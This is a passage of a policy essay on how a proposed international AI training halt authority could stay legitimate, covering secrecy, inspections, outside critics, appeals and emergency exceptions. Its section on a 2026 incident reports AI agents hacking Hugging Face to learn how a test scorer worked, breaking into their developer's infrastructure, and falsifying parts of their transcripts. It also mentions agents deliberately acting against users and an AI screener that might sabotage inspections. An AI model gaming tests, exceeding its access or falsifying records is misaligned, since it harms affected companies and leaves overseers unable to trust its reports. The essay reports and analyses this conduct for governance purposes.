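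| Information | Harm from publishing it | How long the harm could last | What the authority could still publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous methods | Others could train the models that the halt forbids | Until people can build such models safely | The general field and the number of banned methods |
| Trade secrets | Rivals could copy a company's work | Usually a few years | The size and purpose of the run |
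| Military sites | An enemy could learn what a site does or how to attack it | As long as the site operates | Whether inspectors could rule out illegal training |
| Intelligence sources | A government could punish an informant or block a way of spying | Decades, for an informant | Whatever inspectors later confirmed for themselves |

An efficient training recipe is both a trade secret and a dangerous method, and the authority should withhold it because it is dangerous, even if its owner is willing to publish it. A company that failed a safety test might call the result a trade secret to avoid embarrassment. When officials withhold information, they should have to state which kind of harm they are preventing. If they could just mark a file "confidential", they could give an ordinary trade secret the decades of protection that an informant needs.

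Intelligence is the hardest case because the authority would not fully control it. Scher and colleagues suggest borrowing the "third party rule" of intelligence agencies, which forbids passing on shared information without the supplying agency's permission. They note that the rule can keep information even from oversight bodies. If an American tip led the authority to stop a laboratory in India, an American agency could decide whether any reviewer saw the tip.

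The authority could avoid much of this problem by using tips only to decide where to inspect, and basing its orders on what the inspectors found. It could then publish the grounds for an order without mentioning the tip. This would not work if a host government kept the inspectors out, or if the run would finish before they arrived.

### A ban that points to what works

Researchers can't obey a ban unless they know what it covers, and trying them for breaking it is fair only if they could have known. But a rogue developer could learn from a precise list of banned techniques which ones the world's best-informed officials believed would work.

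If there were 1,000 plausible ideas for making training more efficient and ten of them worked, a developer who tested ideas at random would need about 91 experiments, on average, to find one that worked. If the authority published a list of 20 banned ideas that included all ten, the developer would need about two. Banning a broad class of 500 ideas that included all ten would raise that number to about 46, but it would also put 490 harmless ideas off limits to everyone else. Officials could add decoys to the short list, but they would then have to give false reasons for banning them.

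No published design solves this problem. Scher deliberately leaves open which research a treaty should prohibit, and the coalition draft gives broad categories for a technical division to refine. The draft does not specify whether the division must publish its refinements.

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 took the broad approach. It made all data on certain nuclear subjects secret by default, including data that private researchers produced, and let a commission release whatever it judged safe. An AI authority could similarly ban a broad field and publish a list of permitted techniques. The coalition draft already has one for training runs above 10^22 FLOP. Such a list gives researchers fair notice without identifying the best forbidden ideas. But removing a technique that had been on the list for years would draw attention to it, so officials should remove related techniques at the same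 time.

Under the draft, the division also answers researchers' questions about which research is banned. Private answers would let an honest researcher check her own project without alerting anyone else, but a dishonest one could submit fifty ideas and pursue those the division identified as banned. The division could reduce this risk by requiring a detailed research plan with each question and limiting how many questions one person may ask.

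### Who learns what under the coalition draft

The draft protects developers' information fairly well. Inspectors who review code and data before a monitored run may not take data or storage devices out of the building. The Technical Body must log access to the data and guard against copying. These rules protect both the company and patients whose records are in the data.

As the Council's first members, the United States and China would get both reports on the research ban and the Technical Body's unfiltered information. Other members would receive much less. Each could send a representative to the division that defines banned research, and would get an answer if it accused another member of a violation. If a dispute reached the Council, the Council would provide whatever information it considered "appropriate", even if the dispute concerned one of its own members. The Technical Body could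 give other members a summary of its test results for new models, but would not have to.

Whether this meets even narrow transparency depends on who should hold the officials to account. If only the two founders have that role, the draft comes close to meeting that standard. But other members also have powers that they cannot use well without information. Chile could request an inspection of a suspicious site, but it would need credible evidence, and it has no intelligence service to match the founders'. It could also withdraw if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, but it might have to rely on news reports to learn about those events.

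The founders' access cannot make up for this. They would have strong motives to expose each other's cheating but none to expose a favour they had arranged together. As drafted, the agreement therefore fails narrow transparency for members outside the Council.

The drafters could object that secrets are safer with fewer governments. If each government had a 1 percent chance of leaking a file in a given year, the chance of a leak would be about 2 percent with two governments and 33 percent with forty. This is a good reason not to send forty governments a banned algorithm, but it hardly justifies withholding the finding that a data centre in Nevada passed its inspection, since leaking that would do little harm.

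The general public would be entitled to even less. A member that used force against an AI project would have to explain itself publicly, but nobody would have to publicly explain an order to stop a training run. The Director-General may release detailed information if he thinks this is necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. That would allow him to publish a warning, but probably not five years of test results suggesting that the danger was smaller than people had feared. The public would then tend to hear only the evidence for the halt.

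A duty to inform the public would fit the drafters' plans. Scher and colleagues count transparency among the safeguards against authoritarian abuse. They also sketch a path to the agreement that begins with limited public disclosures about emerging risks.

Vitalik Buterin's signature scheme would make the decision itself much more visible. If the signatures had to appear on a blockchain, everyone could see at once if one was missing. They would not know why, because a deliberate refusal would look the same as a lost key or a staff strike. The signing bodies could solve this by signing a public notice with the same keys whenever they refused, so a missing signature without a notice would indicate a fault. The notice would still need to give their reasons.

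### Secret inspections with public findings

Nuclear inspectors have handled similar secrets for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency's standard agreement with states requires it to take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets, and its staff can face criminal penalties for leaks. Governments have also given the agency satellite images and documents about undeclared nuclear work, including in Iran, and would probably share less if they expected it to publish everything.

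The agency also restricts many of its own reports. It sends its detailed yearly report on inspections to governments and gives the public a shorter statement of its conclusions. Its reports on Iran go to its board, which decides whether to release them, but journalists usually obtain them within days. These leaks tell the public more than the rules allow, but a new authority should not count on leaks to keep the public informed.

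Iraq provides the best evidence that inspectors can keep secrets and still inform the public. In early 2003 the American government claimed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. On 7 March Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the UN Security Council in a public session that three months of inspections had found no evidence or plausible indication of this. He also said that documents purporting to show an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. Hans Blix, whose separate commission was looking for chemical and biological weapons, told the same meeting that his remaining work would take months.

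The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it. The inspectors' public findings didn't prevent the war, but they gave other governments and citizens an independent check on claims that rested partly on secret intelligence. ElBaradei could provide that check without publishing anything that would help someone build a bomb.

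A halt authority could do the same, since reporting that inspectors found no illegal training would not reveal how to train a model. But the coalition's Director-General would be in a weaker position than ElBaradei was. If the United States accused another country of a secret AI project and the inspectors found nothing, the Director-General could publish that result only if he thought doing so would reduce the chance of extinction. Even then, the United States could presumably veto publication. The draft should require him to publish the main finding of every challenge inspection and exempt that duty from the veto.

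Arms control also offers a precedent for telling the public less. Under the START I treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates of their nuclear forces in a classified agreement, and each shared almost all the data that its missiles transmitted during test flights. They could reasonably keep this information between themselves because the treaty limited only their own weapons. The coalition would restrict laboratories in dozens of other countries, which would have a much stronger claim to know why.

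### Published reasons and delayed release

Requiring the authority to publish reasons with each halt order would be the easiest remedy and probably the most useful. The statement should name the rule, describe the kind of evidence and set out the conditions for lifting the order. It must also be specific enough to be proved wrong. For example, other scientists could dispute the claim that "the model concealed its actions in seven of ten tests". To pause a run, the draft requires only a statement that "monitoring revealed worrisome behaviour", which is hardly a reason.

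Some details would have to stay in a sealed annex. To keep officials from rewriting it later, the authority could publish a hash of the annex on the day of the order. A hash is a short string that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one letter of the file changes the string, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the string. When the annex came out, anyone could check that it was the document officials had relied on.

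Delayed release would work well for military sites that had closed and for the Council's deliberations. Members could bargain without posturing, but would know that historians and voters would later read the record. Delayed release would not work for dangerous methods, which might become more dangerous during the delay as chips became cheaper.

Two years seems a better default delay for opening files than twenty-five, with a written reason for each extension. The Council could then see how outsiders judged the Director-General's early decisions before renewing his four-year term. With a twenty-five-year delay, he would have left office long before the files opened. Two years would still be too slow for a company whose training run had just been halted.

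### Cleared reviewers and aggregate statistics

That company would need someone independent to look at the evidence now. Cleared reviewers could do this for the public by reading the sealed annex, questioning the inspectors and publishing whether the evidence supported the order. Outsiders already work in sensitive places on similar terms. Scher points out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

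The public would still have to trust the reviewers. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves surveillance in secret, rejected only about a dozen of more than 30,000 applications in its first three decades or so. Critics concluded that it was a rubber stamp. Its defenders replied that officials withdrew or rewrote weak applications before the judges could refuse them. The rejection rate alone could not settle the argument. Reviewers of halt orders should therefore publish how often they made the authority change an order, as well as how often they rejected one, and reviewers who disagreed with the majority should be free to say so. Governments that supplied intelligence would have to agree beforehand to let the reviewers see it.

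Aggregate statistics require less trust. Each quarter the authority could publish how many applications it received, approved, refused and paused, with separate figures for the founders' laboratories and everyone else's. It could do the same for inspections and exemptions. Outsiders could use these figures to detect a pattern of favouritism without learning much about any one laboratory, but they could not tell whether a particular order was justified.

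Statistics can still reveal secrets if the groups are small. If only one company in Norway applied, the figure for Norway would be that company's figure. Changes over time can reveal just as much. If the authority published each country's chip total every quarter, a jump of 20,000 might disclose the size of a new military data centre. National statistical offices deal with this by combining small groups and rounding numbers, and the authority could do the same.

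### Proofs that hide the data

Cryptography might eventually let a developer demonstrate compliance without revealing its code or data. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify that a statement is true without learning anything else. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a system that proves a model computed each answer correctly without disclosing the model's weights. During a halt, a hospital could use something similar to show that it was running an approved model.

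That system covers inference, whereas the halt is mainly about training. One method for checking training is proof-of-learning, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews. The developer saves copies of the weights at intervals and records which data it used between them. A checker then reruns parts of the training to see whether one saved copy leads to the next. But the checker needs the training data to do this. According to the same review, the researcher Yonadav Shavit considered zero-knowledge proofs too inefficient at this scale and proposed that both sides run the checks on a neutral cluster they both trust.

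Inspectors would also need a record of the data entering and leaving a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would tap the data centre's connection to the outside world and process the traffic for later checking. The design is schematic, and the device would supply raw evidence that somebody would still have to analyse.

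A developer can also show that it did no banned or unapproved training by accounting for all the computation its chips performed. A thousand H100s working at half their top speed could perform about 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. If verified records accounted for 95 percent of that, about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP would remain unexplained. This is too little to train a new model above the coalition's limit of 10^24 FLOP, unless the developer continued the secret training for more than a year. But it is enough to exceed the limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training an older model, and it is nearly twenty times the level at which a run needs approval. To rule out an unapproved run, the records would have to account for more than 99.7 percent of the computation.

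A simpler approach might be ready sooner. Scher suggests that an AI system screen a company's code and report to inspectors only whether it found restricted research. The inspectors would not need to read the code, but they would have to make sure the system screened the right code every time. They would also have to trust that it was competent, that nobody had tricked it and that it was not trying to sabotage the inspection.

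All these methods check developers rather than the authority, and they cover only developers whose chips the authority knows about. Even if a company proved that it had obeyed a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, the authority would still have to defend its choice of threshold in public. No proof could establish the right threshold, because it depends on how much danger people will accept and what they would give up to avoid it.

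## Contestation by outside critics

A halt authority could publish its threshold, its reasons and its inspection statistics and still go unchallenged if nobody outside has the time, skill or motive to study them. Buchanan and Keohane therefore think that outside critics must check the information, combine it with what other people know and put it into a form that others can use. The critics' interests must also not coincide too closely with the institution's. A newspaper that only reprinted the authority's quarterly figures would add nothing, but an engineer who compared them with electricity sales might find a data centre that the inspectors had left out.

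Critics should also be able to dispute the authority's goals and its terms of accountability, meaning the standards officials must meet, who enforces them, and on whose behalf. A Kenyan doctors' association might accept every inspection report and still argue that the authority should answer to patients as well as to governments that own chips. Buchanan and Keohane call their view "ecological" because it holds that an institution's legitimacy depends partly on its surroundings. Two authorities with identical charters could differ in legitimacy if only one had capable critics.

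### What officials cannot predict

Officials usually know more about their institution than outsiders do, but they don't know what each outsider has found out. Some groups collect facts about particular issues, and others specialise in putting those facts together. Officials know that somebody might turn scattered, harmless-looking facts into a damaging account, but they can't tell when. Buchanan and Keohane call this "productive uncertainty" and expect it to improve officials' behaviour even if no critic has yet caught anyone.

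Suppose a Director-General keeps granting exemptions to a friend's laboratory. Exposing one exemption takes three facts: an engineer's complaint, an electricity record and the date of a private meeting. If there is a 40 percent chance that outsiders hold each fact, and a 50 percent chance that someone then connects them, the chance of exposure is only 3.2 percent. But if he grants one exemption a month for four years, and the chances are independent, critics have a 79 percent chance of exposing at least one. Productive uncertainty therefore deters habitual misconduct well, but does little to deter a single grave act, such as hiding one training run.

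Contestation also requires critics to have sources that officials don't control. If critics get all their information from the authority's files, officials know exactly what the critics know. Buchanan and Keohane had in mind human rights and the environment, where many independent groups collect their own evidence. In AI, however, the most detailed outside investigation of 2026 took place at the offices of the company being investigated.

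### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No disclosure rule would have helped during the attack, because OpenAI did not know about it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI later invited two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, to investigate. The three published their findings in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

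Wijk and colleagues changed the public account of the attack. OpenAI first reported that the agents broke in to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. After analysing some 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Better protection of the answers would therefore not have removed the main reason for the attack.

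OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but the researchers pointed out gaps in the data, and it invited them back twice and provided more. They didn't learn until the third visit that "PHASEONE" was an agent's name; they had thought it was a stage of the agents' project.

OpenAI set the limits of the investigation, including its dates, which left out the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, thinks that episode was probably more important. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covers the whole incident and describes hiring the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but Wijk and colleagues had no mandate to confirm OpenAI's claims. They could read the logs only on the premises, and OpenAI could remove any non-public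 information from their report. Their private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed thirty in the public one. They state that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to their conclusions, but readers cannot check this.

Three people also could not read that much material in six days, so they relied heavily on AI to analyse it, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have caught one, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). Wijk told reporters that the main problem was the AI's credulity, because it often accepted the rogue agents' own reasoning. The agents had also falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts, though only on a small scale. Anyone judging a halt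 order from thousands of pages of model transcripts would face the same problem.

METR took no payment, though its investigators used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. In a footnote to their report, they write that they knew their conduct might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. They say this affected their judgment calls in drafting and editing, but they stand by their conclusions. The footnote shows how an invitation influences a critic even when nobody makes a threat, and a halt authority that chose its own visitors would have the same influence. Critics need a right of access that the authority cannot withdraw. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, points out that outsiders already examine nuclear and aircraft systems whose makers also care about their intellectual property.

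### Who could watch a halt authority

| Critics | Access | Funding | Threat to independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood | Companies' internal models and logs, by invitation | Mostly donors | Companies can stop inviting them |
| Government institutes | Some unreleased models, by agreement | Taxpayers | Their governments may help run the authority |
| University researchers | Public models, published work, small clusters | Governments, foundations, companies | Company money, and limits on research |
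| The UN scientific panel | Mainly published research | The UN and voluntary donors | States control its mandate |
| Civil society outside rich countries | Local effects, little inside information | Often foreign foundations and aid agencies | Distant donors, sometimes hostile governments |

METR has shown that it can combine information that nobody else holds. For a report in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, and it documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. One company could dismiss its own few cases as accidents, but less easily when the same thing happens at its rivals. The Decoder notes that METR also works with the UK's AI Security Institute and gives technical support to the European AI Office. If the European AI Office enforced a halt in Europe, METR would be advising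 one of the bodies it ought to criticise.

The British institute has expertise and staff who can handle secrets, but it belongs to a government ministry. If Britain joined the coalition, the institute's staff would be disputing a treaty their own ministers had signed. Tenured academics risk less by offending people, but they have access to less information. For example, they cannot check METR's reading of the Hugging Face transcripts, because most of those transcripts never left OpenAI.

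The UN General Assembly set up its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. The panel has 40 members from all regions, who serve as individuals and assess existing research. The panel could challenge the authority's estimate of how fast algorithms improve, and people in many countries would have reason to trust it. But its mandate does not allow it to address military matters or tell governments what to do, so it could not examine an army's data centre or recommend ending the halt.

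Groups such as Research ICT Africa, a policy institute in Cape Town, could find out whether a halt had closed a diagnostic service in Kenya or whether African laboratories waited longer than others for exemptions. The founders' intelligence agencies would have little reason to collect such facts. Buchanan and Keohane rely on outside critics partly to bring in interests that democracies neglect. These groups may therefore matter most to the Complex Standard, but they have the least money and access. A small levy on AI chips could fund them, if national science academies rather than the authority awarded the grants.

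Critics can also be too close to the companies a halt would stop. Buchanan and Keohane's condition requires only that critics' interests diverge from the institution's, so a think tank funded by an AI developer would satisfy it. Its arguments might be sound, but it should have to disclose the funding.

### Critics under a research ban

A halt would weaken most of these critics. Companies with no new frontier models would have little reason to invite METR. Under the coalition draft, Coalition Technical Body officials would test the models that developers could still train, and the draft gives outside evaluators no role. The authority would also interview many of the people best able to judge whether a training method is dangerous, and would monitor their employment, so some of them would probably keep their criticism to themselves.

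In the example of the favoured laboratory, if outsiders' chance of knowing each fact fell from 40 to 20 percent, the chance of exposing the Director-General within four years would fall from 79 to about 18 percent. Halving the number of critics would therefore remove much more than half of the deterrent.

A ban can also stop critics from collecting the evidence they need, and the authority could then reject their arguments for lacking it. Suppose a researcher thinks that algorithms improve 1.3-fold a year, not threefold, so the training limit could safely be higher. To show this, she would have to train models with older and newer methods and compare them. She could do so below 10^22 FLOP without permission, but the authority could answer that small models prove nothing about large ones. If she published which of the newer methods worked best, she might be sharing banned research.

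Scher and colleagues leave some room for such work, since the Technical Body may exempt "safety evaluations" from the training limits. But, as with other exemptions, the Director-General and the founders would decide which experiments qualified, and an institution should not choose which experiments may prove it wrong. The coalition could instead reserve some monitored chips for disputing its claims. Independent scientists would select the projects, and inspectors could block one only for a stated danger. The reserve need not be large. At half their top speed, 500 H100s could take under five days to finish a run of 10^23 FLOP, ten times the level at which approval is needed. The researchers would have to keep dangerous methods secret but could publish what their results implied about the threshold.

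### Complaints about the authority itself

The coalition draft gives broad protection to people who report cheating by governments and companies. It covers employees, contractors, suppliers, officials and researchers, as well as at-risk relatives. It cancels non-disclosure agreements that would silence them and requires members to offer them asylum. Scher and colleagues added these protections because the nuclear inspection system has none of its own for informants whose governments retaliate against them.

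The same article is poorly suited to protecting people who report misconduct by the authority itself. It protects people who tell the coalition or a member government about violations of the agreement or about activities that seriously risk human extinction. An inspector would probably be protected if she revealed that the Technical Body had hidden findings from China, because the agreement forbids that. She probably wouldn't be if she revealed that the Director-General had suppressed years of reassuring test results, because he has no duty to publish them. In either case, she would have no protection if she went to a journalist.

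Even a protected inspector could have trouble keeping her job. The draft requires members to prevent retaliation, but her employer would be the Technical Body, which is not a member. She might be unable to sue, because international organisations usually have immunity in national courts. The Executive Council would decide by consensus whether anyone had mistreated her, so one founder could block the finding.

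The article should expressly cover abuse of power by the coalition's own officials, and reports should go to an office that the Director-General doesn't control. If that office does nothing within thirty days, the inspector should be free to go to legislators or the press, provided she leaves out dangerous methods. An outside tribunal could hear complaints of retaliation, as the International Labour Organization's tribunal already does for the staff of dozens of other international bodies.

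The only way researchers outside the authority can challenge its decisions without going through their governments is to ask the Research Controls division to reclassify a topic. But the division would be reviewing its own decision, and the draft doesn't require it to meet a deadline, hold a hearing or give reasons for a refusal.

Only governments may use the dispute procedure, which mainly deals with their complaints about one another. Canada could raise a concern about how the Technical Body had treated a Canadian company, but the Executive Council, which oversees the Technical Body, would settle it. Scher and colleagues based the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which also encourages governments to take disputes to the International Court of Justice, but their draft omits that step. The draft's procedures let people ask the authority to reconsider, but nobody independent can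 overrule it.

### Kadi and the UN Ombudsperson

Courts pushed the UN Security Council to partly fix a similar gap in its sanctions against suspected terrorists. In October 2001 a Council committee put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people associated with al-Qaeda, and the European Union froze his assets. Nobody showed him the evidence or gave him a hearing. Only a government could ask the committee to remove him from the list.

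Kadi could not sue the Security Council, so he challenged the European regulation that carried out its decision. He lost in a lower court in 2005. In 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the regulation as it applied to him, because he had been unable to defend himself or get effective review by a court. The judges did not claim any power over the Security Council, but European governments could no longer be sure of obeying both the Council and their own courts, which gave them a strong reason to want the UN procedure changed.

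In December 2009 the Council created an Ombudsperson to review requests for removal from the list. Since 2011, any removal the Ombudsperson recommends takes effect after 60 days unless every member of the committee votes against it or a member refers the case to the full Council. By 2017 about 50 people and 28 companies and other organisations had come off the list through this process, and well over half of the decided petitions had succeeded. That success rate does not show that most listings were mistakes, because people with strong cases are more likely to apply and the Ombudsperson considers whether a listing is justified now, not whether it was at the start.

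Kadi came off the list in October 2012, eleven years after he went on it. The post of UN Ombudsperson was vacant for nearly a year after one left in 2017, and another resigned in 2021 over the office's lack of institutional independence. People on most of the UN's other sanctions lists cannot use the office.

Kadi had leverage because the Security Council needed European governments to freeze his money. A halt authority would face the same pressure as long as it needed national governments to enforce its orders, since a Canadian court could refuse to enforce an order that nobody had properly reviewed. Once the Executive Council could switch off chips remotely, or stop them by withholding a signature as in Vitalik Buterin's scheme, there might be no Canadian measure for a court to annul. The charter therefore has to include a right of review before anyone builds either mechanism.

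### An appeal within thirty days

Suppose a Canadian company has approval to train a medical model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which would take 23 days on 500 H100s at half speed. Partway through, the Director-General uses his emergency power to lower the ban threshold to 10^23 FLOP for thirty days, and the company has to stop. If each chip costs $2 an hour, thirty idle days cost the company $720,000.

The UN's procedure would be far too slow. The Ombudsperson normally gets four months to gather information and two more for discussion, and the order would lapse five months before that process ended. The company needs reviewers with security clearance who are ready before any order arrives.

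| Day | What must happen |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Director-General gives written reasons and seals the evidence |
| 2 | The company appeals, and three reviewers from a standing panel take the case |
| 4 | The reviewers get all the evidence, and the company gets a summary detailed enough to answer |
| 8 | The company replies, and outside experts submit comments |
| 15 | Two independent teams report on their own tests of the partly trained model |
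| 18 | The reviewers hold a hearing |
| 20 | They uphold, narrow or cancel the order and publish their reasons |
| 25 | Their ruling takes effect unless the whole Executive Council rejects it in writing |
| 30 | The order ends unless the reviewers upheld it and the Council renews it |

The run should stay stopped during the appeal, because the company can recover from a month's delay, but a mistaken restart might be irreversible. The deadlines are therefore essential, since a late ruling would do the company little good. The reviewers should finish their review even if the Director-General withdraws the order, so that their reasoning is available if he issues another like it.

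The two testing teams would have eleven days, nearly twice as long as METR had on site at OpenAI, to answer a much smaller question. They should use different AI systems to analyse the results, and neither should use the model being tested. If both teams relied on the same system and it accepted claims too easily, they might make the same mistake.

By day 20 the Director-General should have to show a reasonable and credible basis for the order, which is roughly the Ombudsperson's test. Renewal should require stronger evidence, since he would have had a month to look for it. If he had no reasonable basis, the authority should pay the company's $720,000. Compensating companies for every cancelled order would be unwise, because it could make him hesitate in a real emergency.

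The panel would have to be separate from the Technical Body, because either founder can veto that body's decisions. Requiring the whole Council to reject a ruling would then make the consensus rule favor the company, since the ruling would stand if even one founder supported it.

Under the signature scheme, a successful appeal would have to oblige the body that withheld its signature to sign the next weekly approval. A ruling on day 20 could restart the hardware by day 27. Because the ruling would restart everyone's hardware, the reviewers would also have to hear from people who thought the danger was real.

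### Disputing the goal of the halt

An appeal can correct a misuse of the rules, but it can't show that the authority is pursuing the wrong goal. Critics might want it to guarantee poorer countries a share of the permitted computing, or to accept more risk for the sake of new medicines. The coalition draft gives them no way to propose such a change, since only member governments can recommend amendments or expect an invitation to the review conferences.

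The response to the Hugging Face attack is a better model. METR called on AI companies to record such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or thoroughly review investigations of the worst ones, with the ability to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, told reporters that he couldn't know whether the attack was unprecedented, because companies report such incidents voluntarily. He wants to make reporting mandatory. Buchanan and Keohane expect a similar division of labour between independent groups and legislatures.

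A halt authority could give outside critics a formal way to challenge its goals. If the science academies of ten countries, at least five of them outside the rich world, jointly questioned a goal, the Council should have to publish an answer within 90 days and put the matter to the next review conference. A limit of one petition on each subject between conferences would keep opponents from overloading the staff. The Council could still refuse to change the goal, but legislators deciding whether their country should stay in the coalition would have both the critics' case and the Council's reply.

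## When a grim alternative excuses a failed criterion

Officials of a halt authority could admit that their critics were right about a fault and still claim the right to rule, because people would be far worse off without them. Buchanan and Keohane accept a limited version of this defence. In extraordinary circumstances, they think, people could reasonably regard an institution as legitimate even though it failed one or two of the substantive criteria (minimal moral acceptability, comparative benefit and institutional integrity). This might be so if:

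1. no other institutional arrangement is feasible and accessible;
2. the alternative of having no institution is sufficiently grim; and
3. there is reason to believe that the institution has the resources and the political will to correct the fault.

An institution that lacked integrity might qualify, for example, if it gave important protection to basic human rights and every alternative was even less acceptable. One that abused human rights would not qualify merely because it was gradually liberalising trade. Buchanan and Keohane don't discuss whether a far greater benefit, such as preventing human extinction, could excuse such abuse. They think that how much people should expect of an institution depends partly on the value of its benefits, which suggests that a great enough benefit could. But they later write that extreme injustice makes an institution illegitimate, without mentioning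 an exception. A halt authority would therefore have a stronger case for the exception if it lacked integrity than if it violated basic rights.

The exception does little to help an authority that fails comparative benefit. If a feasible rival would do significantly better, the exception doesn't apply. Otherwise, the authority isn't providing the protection that justified having it, and people face the grim alternative anyway. At most, the exception could help an authority whose inspections had broken down for a few months and that was clearly fixing them.

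### The argument from extinction

Scher and colleagues do not mention the exception, but their case for a halt contains most of an argument for applying it. They think that without a halt AI could well kill everyone, that even a 10 percent chance of this is unacceptable, and that no less burdensome plan would prevent it. If we also assume that the authority could and would correct its faults, the exception seems to cover it even while it treats researchers unjustly or breaks its own rules.

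Someone who thinks the danger is negligible will reject this argument at the start. For anyone who puts the chance of extinction at around 10 percent, the alternative is surely grim enough to excuse a failed criterion, but it would also excuse almost anything else. If convicting researchers in secret trials lowered that chance by one hundredth of a percentage point, the trials would prevent 800,000 expected deaths.

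The requirement that there be no feasible alternative is a better safeguard. Scher and colleagues consider several less drastic plans. Governments could wait and pause later, but nobody can reliably predict when AI will become dangerous. AI systems could research how to make more powerful systems safe, but early ones might be incapable or untrustworthy. People could build defences, but some weapons, perhaps including biological ones, may be much easier to use than to defend against. These are serious arguments for a halt, but they don't show that a halt authority must have any particular fault. If a coalition convicts researchers in secret, the obvious alternative is the same coalition with fair trials, and anyone who invokes the exception has to show that this alternative isn't feasible.

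That is plausible for some faults. China might refuse to join a coalition in which it could not veto inspections of its own sites. But it is harder to believe that either founder would abandon the halt because accused researchers were allowed lawyers.

The exception applies only while a repair is not feasible now but will be later, because the authority must be able to correct the fault. Buchanan and Keohane set no deadline, but their conditions imply one that depends on the fault. Appointing an appeals panel might take three months, and amending the treaty three years. After that time, either the repair is feasible and officials have no excuse for not making it, or it was never possible and the exception did not apply.

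In *International authority and the emergency problematique*, the political scientist Christian Kreuder-Sonnen (2019) reaches a similar conclusion about emergency powers in general. He thinks that a measure's benefits can make up for a loss of rights and democratic control only if the measure is truly exceptional, and that permanent powers need at least some democratic legitimacy. This is a problem for the coalition draft, because Scher and colleagues plan for a halt that could last decades. They accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but fear, perhaps rightly, that it would not be enough. But a halt that lasts for decades is a standing form of government for AI, so its faults need a justification that doesn't rely on an emergency.

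### Stretching the exception to consent and openness

Buchanan and Keohane state the exception only for the substantive criteria. They treat a lack of democratic consent and persistent secrecy as grounds for presuming an institution illegitimate. That presumption can be rebutted, but they don't say that a grim alternative would rebut it.

Extending the exception to consent seems reasonable for a short time. If a dangerous training run would finish in nine days, forty legislatures could not vote before then. The authority could order a halt at once and ask the legislatures to vote within sixty days. It would lack consent at first, but it would be visibly correcting that fault.

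The case would be different if the legislatures had already debated the halt and rejected it. The authority could correct that only by persuading them. Its defenders might reply that no democracy has a right to expose everyone else to a lethal risk. That is a better argument, but it concerns the limits of self-government and would apply even if the authority had no faults to excuse.

Extending the exception to openness would undermine it, because outsiders need information to judge whether the authority qualifies. They must be able to tell whether an alternative is feasible, how grim life without the authority would be, and whether officials are repairing the fault.

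### Who decides that the emergency continues

An authority created to prevent extinction could claim the exception every year, since the danger might never go away by itself. Its own officials would also know the most about whether the danger had passed. Kreuder-Sonnen and White's *Europe and the transnational politics of emergency* defines emergency politics as a mode of politics in which people justify departures from convention as necessary responses to exceptional and urgent threats. A halt authority could govern this way for as long as it existed.

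Kreuder-Sonnen explains why such claims are hard to resist. Once officials connect a measure to an existential threat, critics can hardly contest the measure without contesting the threat, which officials usually know more about. Officials can also dismiss complaints about civil liberties as distractions from survival. International organisations rarely take emergency powers unless their most powerful members at least acquiesce, and those members then have reason to keep the powers. Under the coalition draft, the United States and China would have the most to gain from keeping them, and would also control the Executive Council.

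According to Kreuder-Sonnen, hardly any international organisation has legal rules for emergencies, so most take emergency powers informally. The coalition draft does better in one respect, because it limits the Director-General's emergency changes to thirty days. But it sets no comparable limit on the emergency that justifies the coalition as a whole.

The best reply to the objection is that even extreme danger is not evidence that officials are correcting a fault. Neither is a promise to correct it, since officials would make the same promise whether or not they meant it. A budget, a deadline, a recorded vote by both founders, or judges who have begun hearing cases would be much better evidence. Officials could supply this evidence, but only outsiders could confirm it without a stake in the result, so the authority could not keep renewing its own excuse.

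Suppose an outside critic starts out 60 percent confident that the authority really intends to fix its appeals procedure. She thinks an authority that intends to fix it has a 40 percent chance of succeeding in any given year, and one that doesn't has a 5 percent chance of being forced to fix it. If the procedure still hasn't been fixed after one year, her estimate should fall to 49 percent. After three years it should be 27 percent, and after ten years 1.5 percent.

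This reply limits how long the excuse lasts but not how badly the authority may treat people in the meantime. It also depends on capable outside critics, whom a research ban would weaken. And the excuse might expire while the danger remained. A developer would then still have a strong reason not to start a training run that could kill everyone, whatever the authority's legitimacy, but would lose its reason to accept the authority's judgment about which runs are that dangerous. That loss would be serious because developers disagree about the danger. Governments would need to agree quickly on a reformed authority or a replacement.

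### What became of earlier emergency powers

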